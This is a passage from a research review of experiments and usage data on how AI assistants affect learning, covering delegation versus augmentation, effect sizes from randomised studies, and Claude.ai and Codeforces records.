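Advice to learners has produced the most varied results. Hou and colleagues tested 95 undergraduates who were new to construction engineering, and those who followed a structured series of prompts did 0.86 SD better than those who used the AI as they liked. That is a very large effect for a review session, and estimates from small experiments tend to be too high, so the true effect is probably smaller. Franco and colleagues gave some of their 572 students brief written guidance, which led them to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not raise their exam scores. Gallegos also tested written guidance and found a gain of 0.22 SD over AI use without it. Perhaps a procedure changes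 what students do more than written advice does, but this is a guess, because the experiments also differ in subject, length and size.

Kreijkes and colleagues required some secondary school pupils who were reading with an AI's help to also take notes. These pupils scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher than pupils who had only the AI. This fits the research on generation, because taking notes means producing something. However, the pupils who did both may have learned mainly from taking notes, with the AI adding little.

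Fischer and colleagues had 334 university students in Berlin study two textbook excerpts, with an AI tutor available either throughout or only after ten minutes of reading. Having the tutor throughout raised exam scores by 0.34 SD. Having it later raised them by 0.13 SD, which was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against having learners attempt a problem before they get help, because the students who waited spent that time reading and had no wrong answers for the tutor to correct. They also had less time with the tutor. An experiment that required an answer before each hint would be a fairer test.

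Fan describes two experiments that varied feedback on work the learners had done themselves. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Directive feedback, meaning instructions on what to change, nearly tripled the odds that students revised their work, compared with prompts only to reflect. Feedback that combined the two did best. Students who do nothing with a prompt will not learn much from it, though revising is not the same as learning. Beginners especially often failed to act on the reflective prompts, so an augmenting AI can leave learners with too much to do as well as too little.

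Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. The participants improved by 0.98 SD on most of the qualities the researchers measured. The learners did all the practice and the AI only coached, which is a very pure form of augmentation. The gain is one of the largest in this research, but nobody knows whether it would carry over to algebra or programming, where learners can much more easily get the AI to do the exercise.

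Researchers have also varied who controls the help. In one of two experiments at a Chinese high school, Dai and colleagues let some physics students choose the type of AI feedback they received, while the system chose for others. Compared with no AI, the effects on the end-of-term exam ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 SD across both experiments, and none was statistically significant. Any difference due to who chose the feedback was too small for these experiments to detect.

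### Tools built for teaching

OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) concludes that general-purpose chatbots can improve students' work without necessarily producing learning, and that the advantage often disappears or reverses in exams without AI. Educational tools "designed or used with an intentional pedagogical purpose", by contrast, tend to show sustained improvements.

Several randomised experiments support the favourable half of that conclusion:

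- The LearnLM Team assigned 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone either to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, or to continue as normal. The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 SD higher on a test without AI, in an analysis of 1,423 pupils.
- De Simone and colleagues studied 759 secondary school students in Nigeria, some of whom practised English with Microsoft Copilot in after-school sessions that a teacher guided. These students gained 0.24 SD on a test of English and 0.21 SD on their regular school exam.
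- Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without help, but it did not differ significantly from the human-hint group.
- Kestin and colleagues found that undergraduates learned more physics in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes.

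The Sierra Leone experiment also fills a gap in the research. AI companies had already released "learning modes" that guide students instead of giving them answers, but by mid-2026 Fan had found no published evaluation of whether these modes improved learning.

These four experiments show that well-designed AI help can work better than ordinary lessons or no help. None of them had a group with an unrestricted chatbot, so they cannot show that the educational design caused the benefit. The Nigerian experiment used Copilot, a general-purpose tool, and teachers provided much of the educational direction. The experiments by Bastani et al. and Bassner et al. did include both a plain chatbot and a purpose-built tutor, but neither tutor produced more learning than working without AI.

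General-purpose chatbots have also done better than the OECD's summary suggests. Contractor and Reyes's review includes an experiment by Gan and colleagues in which medical students who revised orthopaedics with ChatGPT-4 scored 0.40 SD higher on an unassisted exam than those who used ordinary internet resources. In another, by Kavadella and colleagues, dental students who used ChatGPT for an assignment scored 0.52 SD higher on a surprise test. The OECD is probably right that purpose matters, and a student who wants to learn can bring that purpose to a general-purpose tool. The evidence does not support the idea that only some tools can teach.

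### Modes that few experiments cover

Augmentation has been tested far more than any other mode. Iris, Guided Learning, the hints from ChatGPT, the Turkish tutor and the chatbot in *(Im)Paired Programming* are all examples. Their results have usually ranged from roughly zero to strongly positive, and have rarely been negative.

Delegation has been tested less than it seems. *(Im)Paired Programming* comes closest to testing it, because its agent would edit the files on request and nearly four fifths of the prompts copied the task's requirements. The plain chatbots in the other experiments only made delegation possible. None of these experiments randomly assigned learners to delegate a task and then study the result, an approach that Yan and Gašević expect to preserve learning.

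There is hardly any evidence on co-creation specifically. Agent users in *(Im)Paired Programming* could edit the code alongside the agent, and some did, but the researchers did not assign anyone to do so. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes an experiment with three versions of one AI model: an unrestricted assistant, a version that acted as a teacher, and a system with a workbench where students could write, run and debug programs. The workbench group may have come close to co-creation, though the experiment controlled which tools students had, not how they shared the coding with the AI. Among students with less prior knowledge, scores rose by 28.4 percentage points in the workbench group and by 26.0 and 21.8 in the other two. These differences are hard to trust because only 54 of the 140 students who signed up finished, and each group had fewer than 20 people.

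None of the experiments that Fan or Contractor and Reyes describe tests automation. Some lasted for weeks, but learners used the AI to study or practise, not to run a recurring task without them. A researcher could test automation with the weekly statistics report. One group would schedule an agent to analyse each new file, another would ask the agent for the analysis every Monday and read the answer, and a third would do the analysis with hints. After eight weeks, everyone would analyse a new file without help, which would show whether learners gain anything from asking and checking each week.

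The experiments researchers have proposed would mostly refine what is known about augmentation. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of AI in courses on mathematical proof, suggests comparing a chatbot that gives answers, one that gives only hints, and feedback on proofs students already attempted. All three would use the same model, and students would later solve problems without AI. Fan proposes a similar experiment that would also compare beginners with more expert learners. Either experiment would separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of better teaching material, which the Turkish experiment could not do.

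Real students can also leave the mode they have been assigned. Five of the chatbot users in *(Im)Paired Programming* tried to persuade the chatbot to drop its restrictions, and outside a laboratory they would have opened another one. A school that gives its pupils a restricted tutor should expect a smaller effect than an experiment in which everyone complies, because some pupils will use the tutor for the easy problems and ask an ordinary chatbot for the rest.

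### What stronger agents change

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, *(Im)Paired Programming* used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off for faster replies. Some experiments did not fix the model. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) assigned participants either to a tutor that gave feedback on their software tests or to general AI that could write the tests, and the second group used a mix of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and GitHub Copilot.

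A better model does not necessarily change how much people learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical summary of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though ChatGPT-4 reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5. A proposed explanation is that the students' tasks rarely needed more than the older model could do. This is reassuring about chatbots that answer questions, but it provides little evidence about agents, which let learners hand over more of a task.

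Weaker models also unintentionally left learners some of the work. Oertel and colleagues gave Qwen the description of a grade calculator, one of their three tasks, ten times, and its first attempt failed every time. Participants who did that task with the chatbot had to notice the failure and deal with it. Five participants thought that making mistakes while programming had helped them find the planted faults later. When an agent succeeds on its first attempt, people don't make those mistakes and lose whatever they might have learned from them.

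Students in *(Im)Paired Programming* sent the agent about six prompts each. An agent of late 2026 could probably build the whole game from a single prompt, test it and report that it worked, so the student would have only one result to accept. That would very likely widen the gap in comprehension. The effect on the extension task is harder to predict, because a stronger agent would also give students better code to start from.

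Stronger models could also improve augmentation by giving more accurate hints and explaining errors better, but a more capable model is not necessarily a better tutor. Fan cites a comparison by Borchers and Shou in which the model that followed instructions best also tended to give overly direct feedback that nearly gave away the answer. The longest task in *(Im)Paired Programming* took 50 minutes, and no experiment described here had learners supervise an agent that worked for hours.

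## Experiments that offer AI and observe how learners use it

Most people who learn with AI open a general-purpose chatbot and decide what to ask it. Several experiments reproduce that situation by randomly assigning who may use AI, or what each request costs, and then letting learners choose a mode. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not shows the effect of access. Because learners chose what to ask for, any link between their requests and their results is only a correlation.

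### What access to AI did to later scores

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning an unfamiliar tool, as often happens at work. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do one job while it waits for another. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ticks while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web and read short explanations of the concepts. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to both tasks.

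Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the 27 available. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly sooner. However, all of them completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

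The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the AI group had met fewer errors. The median participant ran into one error during the tasks in the AI group and three in the group without AI. Fixing some of these errors teaches people how the library works. For example, a programmer who calls one of Trio's functions without the word "await" gets a warning that it never ran, and to fix it has to work out how Trio runs functions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because it randomised access to AI, not the number of errors.

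An earlier pilot with 20 people found an even larger gap in quiz scores (d = 1.7), and the AI group did finish faster. The people without AI had lost time on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin supplied hints about it in the main experiment. Most of the time AI saved in the pilot may therefore have come from things the participants were not there to learn.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people practice at skills they mostly already had. They recruited 1,222 US adults online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. During practice, the AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI, and everyone tried three more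 problems alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Effect (d) | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | −0.42 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.19 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

Fan gives −0.42 as the result for all three experiments, but the largest found an effect less than half that size. The largest is also more reliable than the original fractions experiment, which it repeated. In the original, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach 3 by asking the AI. This rule excluded 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the repeat, the researchers tested everyone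 before the AI was available and excluded about 12% of each group.

Adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so some of the effect is probably on effort. In all three experiments, the extra problems that the AI group skipped could account for at most about half of the gap in problems solved. In the repeated fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so skipping did not reduce it. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, working alone feels slower and harder than it did before. They tested people immediately, so the effect might last for months or wear off within an hour.

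In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised students' test scores. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Contractor and Reyes randomly gave about half of them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and about two thirds of those students used it. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students with access averaged about 7 percentage points more than the 56% averaged by those without it, a gain of 0.28 SD. On a surprise test about a week later, they were still 4 points ahead of the other group's 50%, a gain of 0.21 SD.

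On the immediate test, students with access were more likely to break the rules, for instance by looking things up. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one found then about 7% of the time. Students with access also wrote better essays without AI in the second session, by 0.24 SD, though this result is about as uncertain. Overall, a modest benefit is more likely than not, and the scores show no sign of harm.

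Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing. In Brazil, 120 business students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on an AI topic, half with ChatGPT and half with ordinary sources. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5% (d = 0.68). Only 85 of the 120 took the test, though in almost equal numbers from each group. Barcaui did not monitor whether the control group avoided AI. If some of them used it, the true gap is probably larger.

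Access to AI can also improve learners' work without changing how much they learn. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), an experiment with 117 learners, Fan reports that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to knowledge gained or to performance on new material. Learners with ChatGPT also evaluated and planned their own work less than those who had a human expert or a checklist to help with revision. The paper uses the term "metacognitive laziness" for this habit of leaving the AI to monitor one's thinking.

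### Why access helped in one experiment and hurt in others

| Experiment | Time spent learning | Reward for learning | Effect of access (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | About the same in both groups | Lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays | 0.28 at once, 0.21 after a week |
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fractions | Up to the participant | None | −0.19 at once |
| Barcaui | 3.2 hours with AI, 5.8 without | A presentation to classmates | −0.68 after 45 days |
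| Shen and Tamkin | Not significantly different | None, and instructions to finish quickly | −0.74 at once |

Study time explains part of the difference. Barcaui's students used ChatGPT to finish sooner, and spent 45% less time on the work. When Barcaui adjusted for hours of study, the gap shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65. At Middlebury, students had little else to do during the session, and most used the full 35 minutes. Those with access spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes point out that their result holds only for a fixed amount of study, and that students elsewhere may use AI mainly to save time.

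But the programmers with AI spent about as long on the tasks as those without it, and still learned less. Incentives may matter. The Middlebury students knew that the purpose was to learn, and better test scores gave them more chances to win a $100 prize. The programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. That gave them a good reason to let the AI write the code, and junior staff in many jobs have the same reason.

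The tasks also differed. A chatbot's explanation of carbon capture contains much of what a multiple-choice test on the topic will cover, but a learner who is given working code for a timer gets no practice in fixing a broken one. None of these experiments varied the time, the incentive and the task separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Negative results are not the norm, however, as Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 other experiments that gave learners some kind of AI and tested them without it. Many of those experiments used purpose-built tutors or teacher guidance, so the average is weak evidence of the effect of a plain chatbot.

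### Six ways of using one assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of their AI group and sorted the participants by what they had asked for.

| Pattern | What the programmers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
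| Repeated debugging | Asked the AI again and again to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Concepts only | Asked about ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Code, then study | Had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

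In this report's terms, the concepts-only group used augmentation, and the growing-reliance group shifted from augmentation to delegation. The two people who studied the code afterwards also delegated writing it. Their requests for code looked nearly the same as the full delegators', and their follow-up questions added about four and a half minutes.

The six groups' average score, weighted by group size, is about 51%. Adding the 15-point gap puts the programmers without AI at roughly 66%. The seven people who asked only about concepts and the three who asked for explanations with their code therefore did about as well as the programmers without AI. For these ten, using AI thoughtfully seems to have avoided a loss without bringing a gain. Only the two people who generated code and then studied it scored well above the programmers without AI, and a group that small could do so by luck.

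Nobody assigned participants to the patterns in this table, so it does not show which pattern a learner should adopt. Someone who asks four or five good questions about unfamiliar code may have learned more from any method. The same problem applies to the repeated debuggers, who were the slowest group and scored the lowest. Constantly requesting fixes may have stopped them learning, or they may equally have been lost from the start and kept asking for that reason. Shen and Tamkin cannot rule out the second explanation, but their randomised result does not depend on doing so.

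Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after the tasks, which took 35 minutes at most. They acknowledge that skill takes months or years to form and that longer studies should follow. Barcaui found a gap after 45 days, which makes it less likely that such gaps always disappear quickly, though that study covered a different subject. Shen and Tamkin also left code writing out of the quiz so that syntax errors would not lower anyone's score. This means they measured whether people understood Trio, but not whether they could build something with it.

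Since GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely, a newer chatbot would probably have changed little. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, partly because people would spend less time composing questions. Some of their participants spent several minutes writing a single request and reread the instructions while doing so, which may have helped them learn. The gap in comprehension between agent and chatbot users in *(Im)Paired Programming* fits Shen and Tamkin's prediction.

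In the recordings, nine people pasted the AI's code into their files and nine typed it out by hand, as learners are often advised to do. Typing took longer, but the two groups did about equally well on the quiz. Although these groups were also self-selected, the result suggests that copying code by hand is a poor substitute for having to produce it.

### Students who had AI draft, and students who had it explain

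At Middlebury, a research assistant read each student's conversation with ChatGPT and recorded whether the AI had worked with the student, done the work for them, or both. Contractor and Reyes call these uses augmentation, automation and mixed. Their "automation" counts as delegation in this report because the students asked for each draft and could reject it. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations (SD).

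| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | Test, at once | Test, a week later | Essay, at once | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, mostly explaining | 61% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Both | 27% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Delegation, mostly drafting | 9% | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who delegated the writing to ChatGPT in the first session handed in by far the best essays. A week later, writing alone, they did slightly worse than students who had never had AI.

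Contractor and Reyes report a difference of 1.78 SD between delegators and augmenters in how much their essay quality changed from one session to the next. Relative to the control group, delegators' essay quality fell by 1.64 SD and augmenters' rose by 0.14 SD. Most of the difference reflects how good the AI-written essays were. A week later, the gaps between the groups were much smaller, at 0.48 SD on the test and 0.37 SD on the essay.

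Even those gaps are uncertain, because about 70 students used the ChatGPT account and 9% is only about six people. Their later test scores were not significantly different from the control group's, and they had spent about a third less time reading and searching than the augmenters. Students who cared less about the topic might have delegated more and remembered less without either causing the other.

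The mixed group is larger, at about 19 people, and its results are more surprising. A detector flagged 57% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated, yet a week later they did as well as the students who had used ChatGPT mainly for explanations. The programmers who asked for code together with explanations also kept up with their control group. Both results fit Yan and Gašević's view that delegation need not harm learning when the learner also works to understand the result.

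### A sign of self-selection in the fractions experiment

After the repeated fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. The table shows how the group did on the last three problems, when they had no AI.

| Group | People | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Asked mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
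| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% |

The differences in the table may reflect who chose to use the AI in each way, so they don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that avoiding AI is best. The 37 people who ignored the AI solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the control group, which had no AI. Both groups had practised without help, so avoiding AI cannot have caused the gap. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or keener to do them. Scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly between the groups, but that test had only three easy problems, so it could miss real differences in ability.

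Random assignment allows a rough estimate of how much of the answer-seekers' deficit comes from asking for answers. The control group should contain about the same mix of people as the AI group, so about 61% of them would have asked for answers if they could. If asking for hints makes no difference to later scores, these would-be answer-seekers must have averaged about 75% for the control group as a whole to average 77%. The real answer-seekers averaged 65%, so asking for answers would have lowered their average by about 10 points, slightly less than the 12-point gap between them and the control group. If asking for hints also lowered scores, the effect of asking for answers would be smaller, because the two effects must add up to the same overall effect.

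By that calculation, asking for answers does harm, but the apparent benefit of hints over no AI disappears. People who asked for hints solved 76%, and the control group solved 77%.

### Thinking aloud to the AI

A learner's messages may show how much of the thinking they still do themselves. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined this using puzzles from two board games. People solved one puzzle with a chat assistant and then similar puzzles alone. The assistant ran on GPT-5.5 and had access to the best next move. It was instructed to coach the player but give the answer to anyone who asked.

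Li and colleagues labelled every message. They counted "If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three" as thinking aloud, and "What should I do now?" as a request for a solution. Among 139 Connect Four players, those who did well alone had thought aloud in more of their messages. These players also asked for solutions, but were more likely to include some reasoning when they did. The researchers then checked the pattern with 111 Othello players.

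| Share of the player's messages | Correlation with result when assisted | Correlation with later result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for a solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

So the habit associated with winning while the AI was available was associated with losing afterwards. The same pattern appeared in a second game, which makes a fluke less likely. The link with thinking aloud remained after Li and colleagues accounted for each player's self-rated skill, their first move before the assistant appeared and their confidence in it. But one move is a crude test of ability, and people who like to reason about a board might both talk more about it and play better.

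Li and colleagues ran one true experiment, on the AI. They reworded players' real messages while keeping the board and the earlier conversation the same. The AI more often gave the next move when the reworded message asked for it directly, and more often described the position when the message asked about the previous move, such as whether it had been a mistake. Learners can therefore change the kind of help they get from a general-purpose chatbot by rephrasing their questions. Whether the better phrasing makes them better players remains untested.

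On average, having the assistant made little difference to how well people later did alone. In Othello, players with AI finished the assisted puzzle with about 27 of the 64 discs, against about 22 for 100 people who played without it. On the later puzzles, which everyone played alone, the AI group was ahead by a quarter of a disc, a gap that chance could easily produce (d = 0.08). They still rated their own success on those puzzles higher than the other group did.

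Learners in the other experiments judged the effect of AI more accurately. The programmers with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some said they felt "lazy". At Middlebury, students given access to AI guessed that it had added 3 percentage points to their score on the later test, close to the measured 4. Students without access guessed that it would have added 25. Some experience of learning with AI may correct such high expectations, but it did not for the Othello players.

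### Changing the price of help

Researchers can influence how much people use AI without telling them how to use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this by deducting points for help. People put six objects in order by following five logical rules, and earned one point for each solved puzzle. During the middle 20 minutes, two of the three groups could click to have an "AI" reveal the correct place of one object. The AI was simulated and always right. Each click deducted 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other. Five clicks were enough to place all six objects, so people who revealed a whole solution kept 0.5 of a point in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

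| Group | People | Average requests | Improvement alone, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | None | 1.95 |
| High price | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Low price | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 |

On average, people who were charged less for help requested more of it and improved less, as one would expect if help displaced practice. However, the evidence is weak. The difference in requests between the two prices, and in improvement between the low-price group and the group without AI, are significant only by a lenient statistical test. On the final puzzles, which everyone did alone, the groups were equally accurate, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help. This difference in speed is the best-supported effect of the price.

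Wu and colleagues also found that the number of requests a person made was unrelated to how much they improved, after allowing for initial ability. People who spent a larger share of their time working before asking improved more. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% faster solutions. This supports the advice to try first and ask afterwards, but the correlation was barely significant and may not be causal. People who enjoy logic puzzles would probably spend longer on them before asking, and improve more in any case.

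Randomly assigned prices could help separate the effect of asking from differences between people who ask more and people who ask less. If price affects learning only by changing the number of requests, dividing the difference in improvement between two groups by the difference in their requests gives the effect of one request. Of the two priced groups, the one that made 3.34 more requests on average improved by 0.34 fewer objects per minute, or about 0.1 fewer for each request. These differences are so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero. A larger experiment could charge more for an answer than for a hint, and so shift learners from delegation towards augmentation while leaving the choice to them.

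## Usage and performance records from outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, people decide how much work to give to AI, and companies record many of those decisions. Chatbot records include what people asked for, but not what they could do afterwards without the chatbot. Records from websites where people practise programming or mathematics include measures of skill, but researchers have to infer who used AI.

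### How often the person leads

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. An AI model placed each conversation on the Human Agency Scale. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations (H4), while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2% (H1 or H2). The AI-led share varied greatly between tasks.

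| Task | Share of conversations led by AI |
|---|---|
| Making presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting documents to another format | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| All tasks | 18.2% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

People mostly let the AI lead when a task was easy to specify and mistakes were easy to correct. Some of the variation comes from the tasks, since a chatbot can finish a set of slides but a person has to open a printer to repair it. People also differed within almost every type of task, and many of those making slides led the work themselves.

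In 41% of conversations, users asked for the entire output at once, which Shao and colleagues interpret as a sign of delegation. Users most often responded to the AI's output by substantially reworking it, either in the chat or by asking for changes. Someone who asks for a whole report and then requests several revisions could count as leading the task without having written any of the report.

Anthropic classes a smaller share of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation than Shao and colleagues do. In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user just gives an instruction ("directive" use) or asks for a result and then for changes to it. Its January report describes augmentation as conversations in which the user learns, iterates on a task or gets feedback. By these definitions, augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations in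 November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The share was about 82% in the conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed, using the Human Agency Scale's broader definition. The samples are a few months apart, but the definitions probably explain most of the difference. If a user asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual, Anthropic counts the conversation as automation, but the user could be rated as leading on the Human Agency Scale.

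Chatbot users have not moved steadily towards delegation either. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the total, but Fan gives a later figure of 32.6%.

But some delegation may have moved to other products. Anthropic rates how much the AI decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code, its coding agent, scores 0.37 points higher on average than its chat and office products. About two thirds of this difference comes from people delegating more when they do the same kinds of task. For example, the median session that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of messages in the chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Shao and colleagues left Claude Code out of their sample, so their 18.2% probably understates how often people let AI lead.

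### Students and other learners

Coursework accounts for about one in eight conversations on Claude.ai, according to Fan. The most detailed figures on students come from a 2025 Anthropic report, which covers 574,740 conversations. Fan writes that in about 47% of them, students wanted an answer or a finished piece of work with little back-and-forth. They delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%) far more often than simpler kinds of thinking, such as remembering facts.

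This sample of students, which Anthropic identified by university email addresses over 18 days, overrepresented computer science. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* notes that 38.6% studied the subject, compared with 5.4% of US students. The newer June 2026 report does not repeat the analysis, but it classifies what coursework conversations produced: 21% documents and reports, 20% explanations, 11% educational materials and 6% academic papers. An explanation suggests augmentation and a finished paper suggests delegation, though the student may have written the paper's first draft.

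Many people outside education also ask AI to teach them. Shao and colleagues report that users seemed to want to learn something in 70% of conversations, and that the AI taught in 67% of those, or about 47% of all conversations. Only 15% of the teaching conversations concerned academic work. Teaching here refers to what the AI did, so a clear explanation counts even if the user skipped it.

The AI taught about equally often in all 19 countries with enough data, but how people used its answers varied. In countries that scored higher on an index of government readiness for AI, users more often tried to understand the output (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used it unchanged (−0.46). With so few countries, many other differences, such as income or occupation, could explain the pattern.

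Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users on their experience of AI and compared the answers with their usage. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated a lot said so about as often as people who delegated little. This is weak evidence that delegation is harmless, because the respondents were regular users, about 30% of them in computing or mathematical jobs, and self-reports can be wrong. The Othello players in the previous section's experiment overrated how well they did alone. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even while people report learning more.

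### What the labels miss

Both sets of figures come from Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing conversations. An AI model labels each transcript by answering fixed questions about it, such as who led the work. Clio then groups similar conversations and gives researchers only the totals. This protects users' privacy, but it meant that Shao and colleagues could not compare the labels with the conversations.

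They tested their questions on public ChatGPT conversations instead. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so they reworded the model's instructions until all ten matched. Ten conversations per question is a very small test. A model that is right 75% of the time would label all ten correctly about 6% of the time by luck (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), and the instructions had been adjusted to fit those same ten conversations.

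Even perfectly labeled chat records would leave out everything that happens outside the chat. Suppose two statistics students each paste in a regression and ask whether it is correct. One spent an hour writing it and the other got it from a different chatbot, but their conversations look identical. If a third student asked for a complete analysis and then spent the evening redoing it by hand, the record would show only the delegation.

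The ratings of how much a task matters have a similar gap, because they leave out what students lose by not solving a problem themselves. Shao and colleagues rated each task by whether its results could be undone, who would see them and how much damage an error could do. Academic coursework had the lowest average of nine areas, and a wrong answer on a problem sheet does harm almost nobody. People also used the AI's output unchanged more often on the least serious tasks (21%) than on the most serious (13%).

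### Programmers who practise with AI and compete without it

Codeforces is a website where programmers solve practice problems and enter rated contests. They may use AI freely when practicing. The site banned AI in contests in September 2024 but cannot enforce the ban. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 also competed in the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which is for individuals. Both contests ban AI, normally hold their finals in person under supervision, and require contestants to pass qualifying rounds.

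Yao distinguishes substitution, in which AI does the practice for the learner, from complementary use, in which it explains, hints or checks while the learner keeps practising. In this report's terms, substitution is delegation without much study of the result, and complementary use is mostly augmentation. Codeforces does not record whether anyone used AI, so Yao looked for three habits that AI would encourage:

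- solving more problems on the first attempt
- needing fewer attempts for each solved problem
- resubmitting less often within 30 minutes of a failure, partly because people cannot quickly fix code they did not write

Yao combined these habits into a single score for AI-style practice. Programmers could score high either by letting AI do their practice or by using it to complement their own. Yao infers the type of use from who reached the finals rather than observing it directly. Programmers who let AI do their practice are unlikely to get through the qualifying rounds without it, so finalists who practise with AI should mostly be complementary users. The remaining Codeforces users should be a mixture. Fan's summary contrasts "substitute-style" with "complement-style" users but doesn't mention that Yao inferred these types.

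The score itself is open to doubt. After ChatGPT's release, users who had entered their first rated contest since mid-2021 moved towards AI-style practice, and their first-attempt success rose by 5.9 percentage points relative to users who had started in 2015–2018. But users who started between 2019 and mid-2021, before GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT was available, practised in much the same way at the same stage of their careers. The difference from the 2015–2018 group was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, where AI should have helped most. Yao concludes that AI alone does not explain the change. The score does not simply measure skill either, since stronger programmers had slightly lower scores before AI arrived.

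Yao then compared each user's average contest rating before and after ChatGPT's release. The table shows how much the change in rating differed for each extra point on the AI-style score, among users with the same earlier rating.

| First rated contest | Users who were not finalists | Finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −3.8 rating points | −2.7 |
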